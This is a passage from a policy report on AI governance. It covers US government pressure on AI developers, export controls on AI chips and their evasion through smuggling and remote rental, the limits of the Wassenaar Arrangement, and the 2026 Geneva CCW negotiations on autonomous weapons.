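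The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to a de facto licence. The think tank is close to the Democrats, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion from the right. Both seem to be correct about the practical effect, because a company that has watched a rival lose its best product in an evening does not need a legal duty to make it cooperate. In October, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, argued that export controls could keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

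However, developers that cooperate with the government can still be subject to an order. The American and British governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its launch, but the Commerce Department still issued its order three days after the launch. CAISI, which tests models for the department, has agreements with five leading developers and has carried out more than 40 evaluations. But it has about 30 staff and cannot restrict a model or stop another part of the government from doing so.

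Several proposals would replace this arrangement with law. Rasser wants an independent agency that could respond in a range of ways, from requiring a patch for a narrow bypass to suspending access in an emergency. It would have 72 hours to check an urgent claim and 30 days to issue a written decision. The Atlantic Council suggests that emergency orders should expire after 30 days unless the government renews them with new evidence. Under either plan, Anthropic would have known what it had to fix. But the Atlantic Council's time limit would not have changed the outcome in June, because the order lasted only 18 days.

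Of the four tests, the American system does best on enforcement, because a company that depends on US law and US data centres complies within hours. Detection is fairly good, because officials can test a model before the public sees it. Nobody outside the process can judge the system's content. The system is weakest on participation, because it depends on American companies volunteering their models, and the open-weight model that matched Mythos 5 came from Beijing without going through it.

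## Export controls on AI chips and the Wassenaar Arrangement

Export law suits chips better than hosted models because a chip has to cross a border. The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules almost every year. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international body for controlling such goods, has played very little part in these restrictions.

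### Why chips are easier to control than weights

A file of model weights is easy to copy, but only a few companies can make the chips that run it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives TSMC, Intel, SMIC and Samsung as examples of the few that make cutting-edge chips. Chips and the data centres that hold them are also the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint.

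Training a leading AI model can occupy 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips for months, and serving it to users can take even more. If each 24-accelerator copy of Kimi K3 could answer 500 people at once, a service with ten million simultaneous users would need 20,000 copies, or 480,000 accelerators, while an intelligence agency serving 500 analysts would need only one copy, or 24 accelerators.

Small numbers of chips are very hard to find. Scher cites research showing that developers worked out around half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

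Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a study of security hardware for AI chips, propose an international registry of chip factories, powerful chips and data centres. They accept that malicious actors could probably still get small amounts of unregistered computing power. Their formula for finding tampered chips by random testing shows why. If inspectors check a share *p* of all chips and *n* of them are bad, the chance of finding at least one is

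1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The same formula applies to spot checks on whether registered chips are where they should be. If inspectors check one chip in a thousand, they have a 63% chance of catching somebody who has diverted 1,000 chips, but only a 2% chance of catching somebody who has diverted the 24 needed for K3. Chip controls are therefore much better suited to slowing a rival state's AI industry than to keeping a model from a criminal gang.

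### The American rules since 2022

The first rule, from October 2022, required a licence to sell China any AI chip that exceeded two limits, one on computing speed and one on how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded by designing the A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly, and legally sold them to China. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap by dropping the second limit.

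The rules now rely mainly on a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800, compared with the 2023 threshold of 4,800.

In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, to its export controls. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs says these controls were meant to delay China's advanced AI and impair its chip industry. BIS issued the Diffusion Rule in January 2025 but never enforced it.

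US policy changed direction on 8 December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China in exchange for a 25% fee for the US government, according to JD Supra, a legal news service. Until then, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had reviewed such sales under a presumption of denial, meaning it normally refused them. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this in January with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

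The exporter must have an independent American laboratory test a sample from each shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. The exporter may ship to China at most half as many units of a product, such as Nvidia's H200, as it ships to customers in the United States.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in the bureau's announcement that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The commercial argument is reasonable, since Chinese developers who use Nvidia chips also write their software for them. But the H200 was still as useful to the PLA as it had been the previous month. The change also makes it harder to ask other governments to forgo sales for security reasons.

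Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's branch in any country. The Diffusion Rule moved this requirement into a new worldwide one, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then said it would not enforce. This left it unclear whether the older requirement still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026) says that it did. Quartz (2026) reports that the issue was whether Chinese AI companies had been able to get chips through their operations in countries such as Malaysia. The guidance did not require genuine data centre operators to stop using the chips they already had.

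Under the two decisions of 2026, a Chinese company that wants H200s in Shanghai gets case-by-case review, but its branch in Malaysia, oddly, still faces a presumption of denial.

### Smuggling

In 2025, American prosecutors uncovered one of the larger known chip-smuggling networks. It smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). Prosecutors alleged that buyers obtained the chips by claiming the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries where the sale was legal. Workers in American warehouses replaced the Nvidia labels with those of a made-up company, and the shipping papers described the goods as ordinary computer parts. A Texas businessman and his company pleaded guilty.

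The Justice Department announced the case on the same day that Trump announced the H200 sales. The timing was probably awkward for prosecutors, though it does not excuse the smugglers, who had lied on shipping papers and paid no fee.

A sum of $160 million buys about 5,300 chips at roughly $30,000 each. If anyone had kept a registry of the chips, spot checks of one in a thousand would have had a better than 99% chance of finding at least one missing.

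The total number of smuggled chips is very uncertain. In 2025, researchers at CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to rely on public evidence of a secret trade, such as press reports of large deals. The prosecuted network's 5,300 chips would be about 4% of the middle estimate.

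AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) gives a newer and much higher figure. It reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis has data showing that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. If each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly a million H100s, or somewhat fewer of the newer models, which draw more power. This total seems to cover several years, so it does not necessarily contradict the CNAS estimate. However, it deserves less weight because AIAIAI.FYI gives no error range.

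### Renting chips abroad

Instead of smuggling chips, a Chinese company could rent them in another country, such as Malaysia, and send its data there. After the 2023 rule, CSET advised BIS against controlling such rentals by American cloud companies. One reason was that the most worrying case, Chinese cloud companies' own data centres abroad, already needed licences.

BIS eventually took a different view. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre that will provide a significant amount of computing power to Chinese companies. (The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence", as a presidential order requires.) Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined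 TPP of 12 million, at one data centre or across several linked ones. The number of chips this allows depends on the model:

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to reach 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 5,000 | 2,400 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 760 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 570 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 330 |

In three months, 760 H100s could do about 2% of a 10²⁶-operation training run. They could also run more than 30 copies of Kimi K3. The threshold makes it difficult to train a leading model on rented chips but still allows substantial use of one.

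The rule is on firmer legal ground than the June order against Anthropic. Its licence requirement applies to the shipment or transfer of chips, which BIS clearly has the power to control, although AIAIAI.FYI describes the rule as treating remote access as an export. The legal position is less clear for data centres that received their chips before the rule existed. BIS requires them to get a licence within 90 days to keep serving Chinese customers on a large scale, and Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's claims about their past conduct contestable.

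Detection depends mainly on data centres checking who owns their customers. These checks should catch a subsidiary of Alibaba but may miss a shell company like the one MiniMax used to resell access to American models. BIS also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion too high. It exempts American companies that report their shipments. It has threatened import restrictions and tighter licensing for countries that tolerate evasion.

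So far, companies seem to be taking the rule seriously. By 5 December, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. Past enforcement looks less impressive. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that members of Congress are examining whether officials mishandled an investigation into the diversion of chips through Singapore.

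### Evidence that the controls bite

In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has abundant electricity, so power is not the main constraint. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy than Nvidia's for the same work.

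Comparing two sites can mislead, because China could spread its chips over more sites, and a Huawei data centre provides little information about smuggled or rented Nvidia chips. But the American lead of about five to one in the top 500 AI supercomputers also suggests a large gap.

It is harder to tell how much of the gap the controls caused. Nvidia was far ahead of Huawei before 2022, and American companies would probably have spent more on data centres anyway. The best evidence that the controls have had an effect is that smugglers relabel servers and Chinese developers rent chips in Malaysia, which would be unnecessary if Chinese buyers could get enough good chips at home.

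Distillation, smuggled chips and more efficient training could all help to explain why the gap in models is only a few months. The chip shortage may have less effect on whether China has a good model than on how many people and agencies can use one at once.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The United States could act without waiting for other countries because its rules cover many chips made abroad with American technology, including those TSMC makes in Taiwan. Countries usually coordinate export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which is slower. It succeeded CoCom, the committee Western states used to keep technology from the Soviet bloc, in 1996. It has a small secretariat in Vienna and 42 members, including the United States, Japan, South Korea, India, Ukraine, Russia and almost all of the European Union.

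Members agree on two lists, one of munitions and one of dual-use goods, including electronics, computers, telecommunications equipment and software for information security. Each entry describes an item by its technical features, such as a chip's speed, so that customs officers in different countries can apply the same definition.

The Wassenaar lists have no legal force of their own. Each member writes them into its own law, decides which licences to grant and prosecutes its own offenders. Members cannot veto one another's sales, as CoCom's members could, although they tell one another about certain licence refusals. An exporter of a listed item therefore has to ask its government for permission, and the government is free to grant it. The arrangement also has no inspectors or penalties.

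Every Wassenaar member must consent to a new entry on the control lists, which gives Russia a veto. Since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, members have struggled to add new technologies such as quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment, and Western governments largely blame Russia. Russia has an interest in weak lists because it buys restricted parts through intermediaries for its drones and missiles. Removing Russia would also be difficult, because the members would have to agree on how to do it.

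China is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement and has no duty to apply its control lists. Admitting China would improve participation but give it a veto over any control on the chips it wants. Under its founding document, the arrangement is not aimed at any state, which makes it an awkward fit for a policy openly aimed at China. Taiwan, where most of the chips come from, is also not a member, nor are any of the five countries that BIS singled out over diversion.

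### Matching controls outside the arrangement

Governments that agree on new controls have started adopting them without the consensus that the Wassenaar Arrangement requires. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands each restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment under national law. From 2024 Britain, France, Canada and others adopted similar controls on quantum computers and other new technologies, and the United States eased licensing for countries whose rules matched its own. In 2025 the European Union added such items to its common control list.

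The Netherlands matters most because the Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the machines that print the finest circuits. Martindale (2026), in *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win*, reports that the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply, in June 2026. The Dutch and American governments still disagreed about the MATCH Act, an American bill on chipmaking equipment.

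Small groups of supplier countries can act faster than Wassenaar and write stricter rules, and a few members are enough if they make everything important. But these groups depend heavily on American pressure and on each government's willingness to lose sales. That willingness may fade if Washington reopens its own trade whenever the terms are good enough, as it did with Nvidia's H200 chip.

### Intrusion software, or the trouble with lists

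Wassenaar members have already tried to control hacking tools, with poor results. In 2013 they added entries on "intrusion software" to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. The term covered software designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a computer's protections. The software also had to extract or change data, or make a program follow instructions from outside.

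That definition fits both spyware and the sample attack that a security researcher writes to prove that a flaw is real. The drafters had tried to avoid this problem by leaving intrusion software itself off the list and controlling only the tools that create, deliver or operate it, along with the technology for developing it. But a researcher in Canada who explains a new flaw to a software company in California may well be exporting such technology.

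The United States proposed its version in May 2015 and received hundreds of comments, many from security companies and researchers who feared needing a licence for ordinary work. It withdrew the proposal within months. That autumn HP withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo, which pays researchers to reveal flaws so that manufacturers can fix them, because it could not be sure of complying with Japan's rules in time. In 2017 Wassenaar's members agreed on exemptions for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. The American rule took effect in 2022, more than eight years after the original decision.

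The spyware trade continued despite the Wassenaar controls. Italy, a member of the arrangement, gave the spyware company Hacking Team a broad export licence and revoked it only in 2016, after a leak exposed the company's customers. Israel, home of the best-known spyware company, NSO Group, is not a member, although it follows the arrangement's control lists.

AI models would be even harder to list. A definition based on purpose would miss most of them, because general-purpose models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro can write working attacks even though they weren't designed for hacking. A definition based on ability would have to name a test and a score. Open-weight models catch up with leading models within months, so by the time 42 governments had agreed on a score, a freely available model would probably have passed it. Wassenaar's general rules also exempt software that is available to the public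 without restrictions on redistribution, which covers many open-weight models.

An article in Just Security similarly argues against export controls on open-source models, saying they would likely be porous and disrupt innovation. It recommends that policymakers instead assess the risk of each model and choose how to release it accordingly. That is sensible advice for a government with authority over the developer, but it does not help the United States with a model developed in China.

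### Chokepoints after the weights are public

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a developer has published a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a stage that everybody has to pass through and that few suppliers control. Published weights no longer qualify, but chipmaking machines still do, as do large orders of chips and, since November, large chip rentals.

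Commey's model of withheld models distinguishes when an actor can download the weights from when it can use them effectively, which for a model as large as K3 also requires the hardware. Chip controls can delay effective use even when the weights are available immediately. That delay could be long for an army that wants to run thousands of copies, but the controls will barely affect a ransomware gang that rents three servers for a weekend, because the November rule does not cover rentals anywhere near that size.

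In August 2026, Just Security published a broader challenge, arguing that American strategy relies on outdated assumptions about where the chokepoints are. Gomes worries that restrictions push users towards informal channels and providers that nobody can audit, and would prefer to build verification into the chips. Both have a point about small users. The case for controlling chipmaking equipment is stronger, because even China, which has far more money than any gang, has not yet managed to replace ASML's best machines.

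### Do the controls speed up Chinese chips?

The main objection to the controls is that they help Huawei. When Chinese companies cannot buy Nvidia's best chips, they have to buy Chinese ones, and the revenue pays for better designs. The United States could end up with less influence over China and a stronger competitor in other markets.

The Chinese government would have wanted its own chips even without American controls. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes a plan it adopted in 2014 to lead the world in every part of the semiconductor industry by 2030. The controls probably changed private companies' behaviour more than the government's. Before 2022, a company like Alibaba had little reason to buy slower Chinese chips, but now it has to plan for the possibility that Washington will cut off its supply of foreign ones.

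Beijing is spending as if it expects to lose access to foreign chips. James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, describes a draft plan for a network that would use 80% domestic chips, with a target date of 2028. James also warns that China may not be able to make enough of them. China can pay for more factories, but they need equipment whose export the Netherlands, Japan and the United States restrict.

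The objection is therefore stronger against controls on chips than against controls on the machines that make them. A ban on chips alone would give Huawei a protected market, but the equipment restrictions keep it from making enough chips to supply that market, at least for now. Selling H200s to China might win back some of Huawei's customers, but it would also relieve the shortage that the controls were meant to create. China's government wants 80% of chips to be domestic, and it is unlikely to abandon that aim because the US has temporarily loosened its controls.

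## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Russia can block new entries on the Wassenaar lists, and it can also block agreement in the main talks on autonomous weapons. These take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty for restricting weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike civilians and soldiers alike. Its 128 parties include the United States, Russia and India, as well as China and Israel, which are outside Wassenaar.

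The CCW is a framework with few rules of its own about particular weapons. States add those rules in protocols, and each party chooses which protocols to join. The five protocols so far cover undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and munitions left behind after a war. The parties adopted the latest in 2003, according to Løvold (2026), *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a fund that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, but he has also published the most detailed account of the negotiations.

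The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decide everything by consensus, so one state can stop a meeting from adopting its agenda. Many other international bodies let a majority settle at least procedural disputes.

### Thirteen years of talks

The parties first agreed to discuss lethal autonomous weapons in 2013. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts.

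In 2019 the group produced eleven guiding principles, which are not binding. Under one of them, states that develop or acquire such weapons should consider "the risk of acquisition by terrorist groups", along with physical security, hacking and proliferation. A government that considers the risk can still sell the weapons without violating this principle.

The group's next major task, from 2024 to 2026, was to draw up "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which meant drafting the contents of an agreement without deciding whether it would be a treaty. Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the group. The Dutch government noted that the parties wanted the work done by the end of 2025 if possible, but it took until 4 September 2026.

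In den Bosch summarised the agreed elements a week later at a preparatory meeting, of which the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is an automatic transcript. They include:

- a description of what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon;
- a statement that international humanitarian law, or the laws of war, applies to these weapons;
- a requirement for human control and judgement, so that their use complies with that law;
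- measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, based on the idea that people must be able to understand its likely effects;
- measures on responsibility and accountability.

The consensus rule shaped the text. In den Bosch removed one paragraph because the delegations could not agree on whether to use "shall" or "should" in it. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained in the group's last week that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounds like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have.

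The group weakened the text further on its last day. On Thursday 3 September, Armenia welcomed the draft's safeguards on reliability and bias. The following week, Brazil complained that the adopted version omitted reliability, predictability and traceability, which every earlier version had mentioned. Austria blamed last-minute demands from "a few delegations". NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), which relays a Washington Post investigation, attributes the changes to the United States and Russia.

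Governments also disagreed about what they had just accepted. France said the report confirmed a two-tier approach, under which states would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Cuba said the text did not reflect this approach.

The proliferation of these weapons got even less attention. Armenia had wanted the text to cover the risks of transferring them and of their diversion to other users. Thursday's draft did not cover this, and nothing suggests that anyone added it on Friday.

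### What governments wanted

At the September meeting, Russia saw no "convincing arguments" for new restrictions. It said that existing law covers autonomous weapons, that these weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should decide how to control its own. The claim about existing law is correct but incomplete. The laws of war forbid indiscriminate attacks, but they do not specify how long a machine may search for targets on its own or how much its commander must know about what it will find.

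The United States praised the agreed elements and asked for a multiyear mandate, with more meetings, expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. It has made clear elsewhere that it prefers voluntary guidelines. In October the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command, and a strict treaty could obstruct its plans.

China called for "continuous development of rules" and a "mutually acceptable mandate", wording compatible with almost any outcome. In a 2022 working paper it had proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but defined them so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. For example, a weapon would have to be impossible to stop after launch and able to learn and expand its own abilities. India wanted more time and opposed stigmatizing new technology or creating a rival set of rules elsewhere.

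Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that support a treaty. They proposed 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to Løvold (2026) in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. Austria argued that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way. Singapore also wants binding rules, but it objected that a treaty without the states that build these weapons would "hardly be considered effective".

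The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, was much less divided. On 29 October 2026 its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". A draft resolution a year earlier had asked the parties only to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations". Russia, the United States, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against the 2026 text. American opposition is fairly new. Only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against a similar resolution in 2024.

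The Assembly cannot require the CCW to act, however. An "instrument" could also be a set of voluntary guidelines, so the 163 votes were not all votes for a treaty.

### The conference of 16–21 November

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference had to decide what would happen next. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the relevant committee, had proposed 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

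The trouble began the week before, on 12 and 13 November, when two annual meetings on existing protocols ended without adopting their agendas because Russia wanted to limit when observers could speak. Russia's main target was the European Union, which often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Under the Russian terms, observers would speak only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner", and the whole segment would stop if any state complained (Løvold, 2026: *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*). Ireland called this "a prospective veto", and the United States also objected to the terms.

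Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that Russia blocked the review conference's agenda on Monday. The United States then proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. To get around the veto, delegations met informally all week without the EU and other observers, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026).

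Pakistan said on Tuesday that the decision would make or break the CCW's credibility. By Wednesday the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 supporters, according to its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The headline slightly overstates their support, because Jurist, a legal news service, describes the 98 as either supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. Still, a clear majority backed Schialer's proposal, and about a dozen states wanted a deadline of one year.

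**Thursday.** By evening, all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which diplomats put around words they have not agreed.

On Friday, the Russian delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, describes Russian and American delegates huddled around the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, as the 6 p.m. deadline approached.

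**Saturday.** The delegations announced a deal at 4:30 in the morning. The successive drafts, which Løvold (2026) describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, show what the supporters of a treaty gave up:

| Time | What the expert group would do |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" |
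| Friday afternoon | negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | produce "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the 2:00 version. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel, like Russia and the United States, resisted binding rules, and that France proposed a mixture of binding and non-binding ones. The treaty's supporters gave way because they feared getting nothing. "We cannot leave the table with empty hands," said Frederico Meyer, a Brazilian ambassador.

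### What "elaborate" allows

Under the final mandate, the expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding. The Swiss foreign ministry called this "a significant step forward" (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The International Committee of the Red Cross, which had asked for binding rules within a year, said it regretted the outcome.

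The change of verb probably matters less than the fight over it suggests. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored a General Assembly resolution that set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the resulting treaty in 2024. But that resolution called for a "convention", whereas the Geneva mandate mentions only an "instrument", so the loss of "protocol" was the larger concession.

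The Swiss have a point, because the new group can write a whole agreement, while the previous one could only list elements. But any party can still block that agreement in 2028, under the same rule that let a few delegations remove parts of the elements on the last day in September.

### A treaty under the four tests

Suppose the parties do adopt a binding protocol in 2028, based on the elements they agreed in September.

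Russia, Israel and the United States would probably decline to join the protocol, and neither Iran nor North Korea belongs to the CCW. Russia makes the V2U attack drone, and Iran is the state most likely to give the Houthis something similar. The protocol could still cover most of Europe and Latin America, including several large arms exporters.

Its content would depend heavily on what "control" means. Italy said in September that people can exercise it "directly or indirectly". A government could argue that whoever chose the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia controlled the drone indirectly, even though its software had to pick the final target. (The attack may well have been illegal anyway, because the laws of war already protect civilian sites.)

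The September elements contain no rule on transfers, which is their biggest gap for proliferation. The 1997 landmine treaty, by contrast, forbids its members to transfer anti-personnel mines "to anyone". A protocol based on the September elements could require a government to control its own drones carefully but let it sell the same model to a neighbour that lacks such controls.

Enforcement would be weak. The CCW's existing protocol on mines obliges its members to punish people who break its rules and to consult one another about problems, but it has no inspectors. The members meet every year to review how the protocol is working, and this was one of the two meetings that Russia stalled just before the review conference.

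### Why autonomy is hard to verify

An inspector can count missiles or measure a warship's guns, but autonomy can be a setting in a drone's software. Two drones might have the same camera, computer and radio, and both might be able to recognise a vehicle. One sends a picture to its operator and waits for permission to attack, while the other attacks at once. The difference may be a single line of code, so an army could show inspectors the first version and load the second after the inspection.

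Inspectors could record a cryptographic hash of the approved software, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the file, and compare it with the hash of the software on drones in service. But armies at war update their drones often, and every update would need a new inspection. Governments would also have to show their code to foreigners, who could learn what the drones recognise and how to fool them.

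Testing how a drone behaves does not solve the problem. If the software attacks without permission in one trial out of a thousand, inspectors need about 3,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Even that many trials would miss software that attacks without permission only when it is not being inspected.

The lack of a radio on the later V2U drones showed that nobody was steering them, but finding a radio on a drone does not show whether it needed human permission to attack. A treaty that banned attack drones without a radio link would be easier to verify, but an army could comply by fitting a radio and not using it.

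States could instead keep records of who authorised each attack and produce them when somebody alleges a breach. The ground station could store these records, so they would survive the loss of the drone. They would make honest states easier to trust and might help a court find the responsible commander, but they would not expose a state determined to forge them. This approach also depends on traceability, which negotiators dropped from the text in September.

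### Would it reach armed groups?

In a civil war, the laws of war bind organised armed groups as well as the government, even though the groups have not signed the treaties. The CCW's parties extended the convention to civil wars in 2001, but each new protocol can set its own scope, so the drafters of a protocol on autonomous weapons would have to include civil wars again. The protocol would apply only in countries whose governments had accepted it. It would not cover lone attackers or most criminal gangs, because their violence does not usually amount to an armed conflict.

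A group can be bound by a rule and still break it. Boko Haram already ignores the much older rule against killing civilians and is unlikely to follow one about software. Some groups do care about such rules, especially those that hope for recognition as a government. More than fifty have signed a pledge against anti-personnel mines with Geneva Call, a Swiss organisation that negotiates with armed groups.

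National criminal law looks more promising. The landmine treaty requires each member to make the banned conduct a crime for anyone on its territory or under its control. A similar clause in an autonomous weapons treaty would let police arrest an engineer building target-selecting drones for a militia, or a dealer who knowingly supplied the software. Murder and terrorism laws already cover an attack itself and often the preparations, so the clause would help most in countries whose laws on preparation are weak.

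Proof would also be easier to get than in an arms inspection. Police can seize a suspect's computer and read the code, which no inspector can do to an army. But this works only where there are police, and armed groups are strongest in places like northern Yemen, where the state is absent or the group has replaced it.

### Leaving the consensus forum

Before the conference began, Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process" outside the CCW. Afterwards, Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people would have to pursue rules elsewhere.

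Negotiating outside the CCW has produced treaties before. In 1996 the CCW's parties agreed only modest limits on landmines, so Canada invited willing states to negotiate a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. Those states could make decisions by a two-thirds majority, and 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa in December 1997. Norway started similar talks on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, after the CCW's parties failed to agree on negotiations in 2006. Those talks produced a treaty in 2008. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have not joined either treaty.

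Another option is to take a treaty to the General Assembly, which can adopt it without consensus. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, and the Assembly adopted it by vote within a week. China abstained but joined the treaty seven years later.

Panama suggested looking at a route within the CCW. Article 8 lets a majority of the parties, or 65 of the 128, call a special conference on a new protocol. Supporters of a treaty seem to have enough votes to call one, but the conference would probably decide by consensus, which would give Russia its veto back.

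Not every state that favours negotiations wants to move them out of Geneva. South Africa, for example, warned in September that splitting the talks could deepen the divisions between states. Russia called other forums "counterproductive", and it has an obvious interest in keeping the subject in Geneva, where it can block a decision.

The case for leaving depends largely on whether a treaty changes the behaviour of states that stay out. The landmine treaty provides some evidence that it can. More than 50 countries had produced anti-personnel mines before the ban, and about a dozen still do or reserve the right to. The legal trade in them almost disappeared, partly because several countries outside the treaty stopped exporting. The United States, which never joined, has barely used such mines since 1991. The cluster munition treaty also affected companies in countries that had not signed it.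 Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, stopped making them in 2016, after many banks and pension funds had stopped investing in their producers.

The war in Ukraine provides much of the evidence on the other side. Russia has laid huge numbers of mines there. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024, although Ukraine is a member of the landmine treaty. Five countries that border Russia have left that treaty: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in December 2025, and Finland and Poland in early 2026. Lithuania had already left the cluster munition treaty. Ukraine declared that it was suspending its obligations under the landmine treaty, but the treaty does not allow suspension, and a member at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the war ends.

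The treaty did constrain the five countries that left, since they had kept its rules for years and gave the required six months' notice. They left when they began to fear an attack from a neighbour that had never accepted the treaty. American restraint may also be weaker evidence than it seems, because the United States had little need for mines in most of its wars after 1991, and states give up weapons more easily when they do not expect to need them.

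That is a bad sign for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Armies want more autonomy each year because jamming cuts their drones off from their operators, and Poland and the Baltic states would probably not sign. Autonomous weapons would also be harder to stigmatize than landmines. Anyone who finds a landmine in a field can recognize it, but investigators needed wreckage and unencrypted code to establish that the Zaporizhzhia drone had no operator.

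Armed groups that could no longer easily buy mines now make their own, and in several recent years these improvised mines caused more recorded casualties than any other type. The groups could also build their own drones, since the parts are on general sale and the recognition software is free.

A parallel treaty could still be worth having if it banned transfers. Its members could agree not to sell target-selecting weapons or the specialised software for them, and to prosecute companies that did. This would not affect Russia's drone factories, but it might keep finished weapons from armed groups that cannot mass-produce their own. The CCW talks can continue in the meantime, as they did on mines after 1997, so supporters could start without giving up on the major powers.

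## Declarations, company pledges and technical standards

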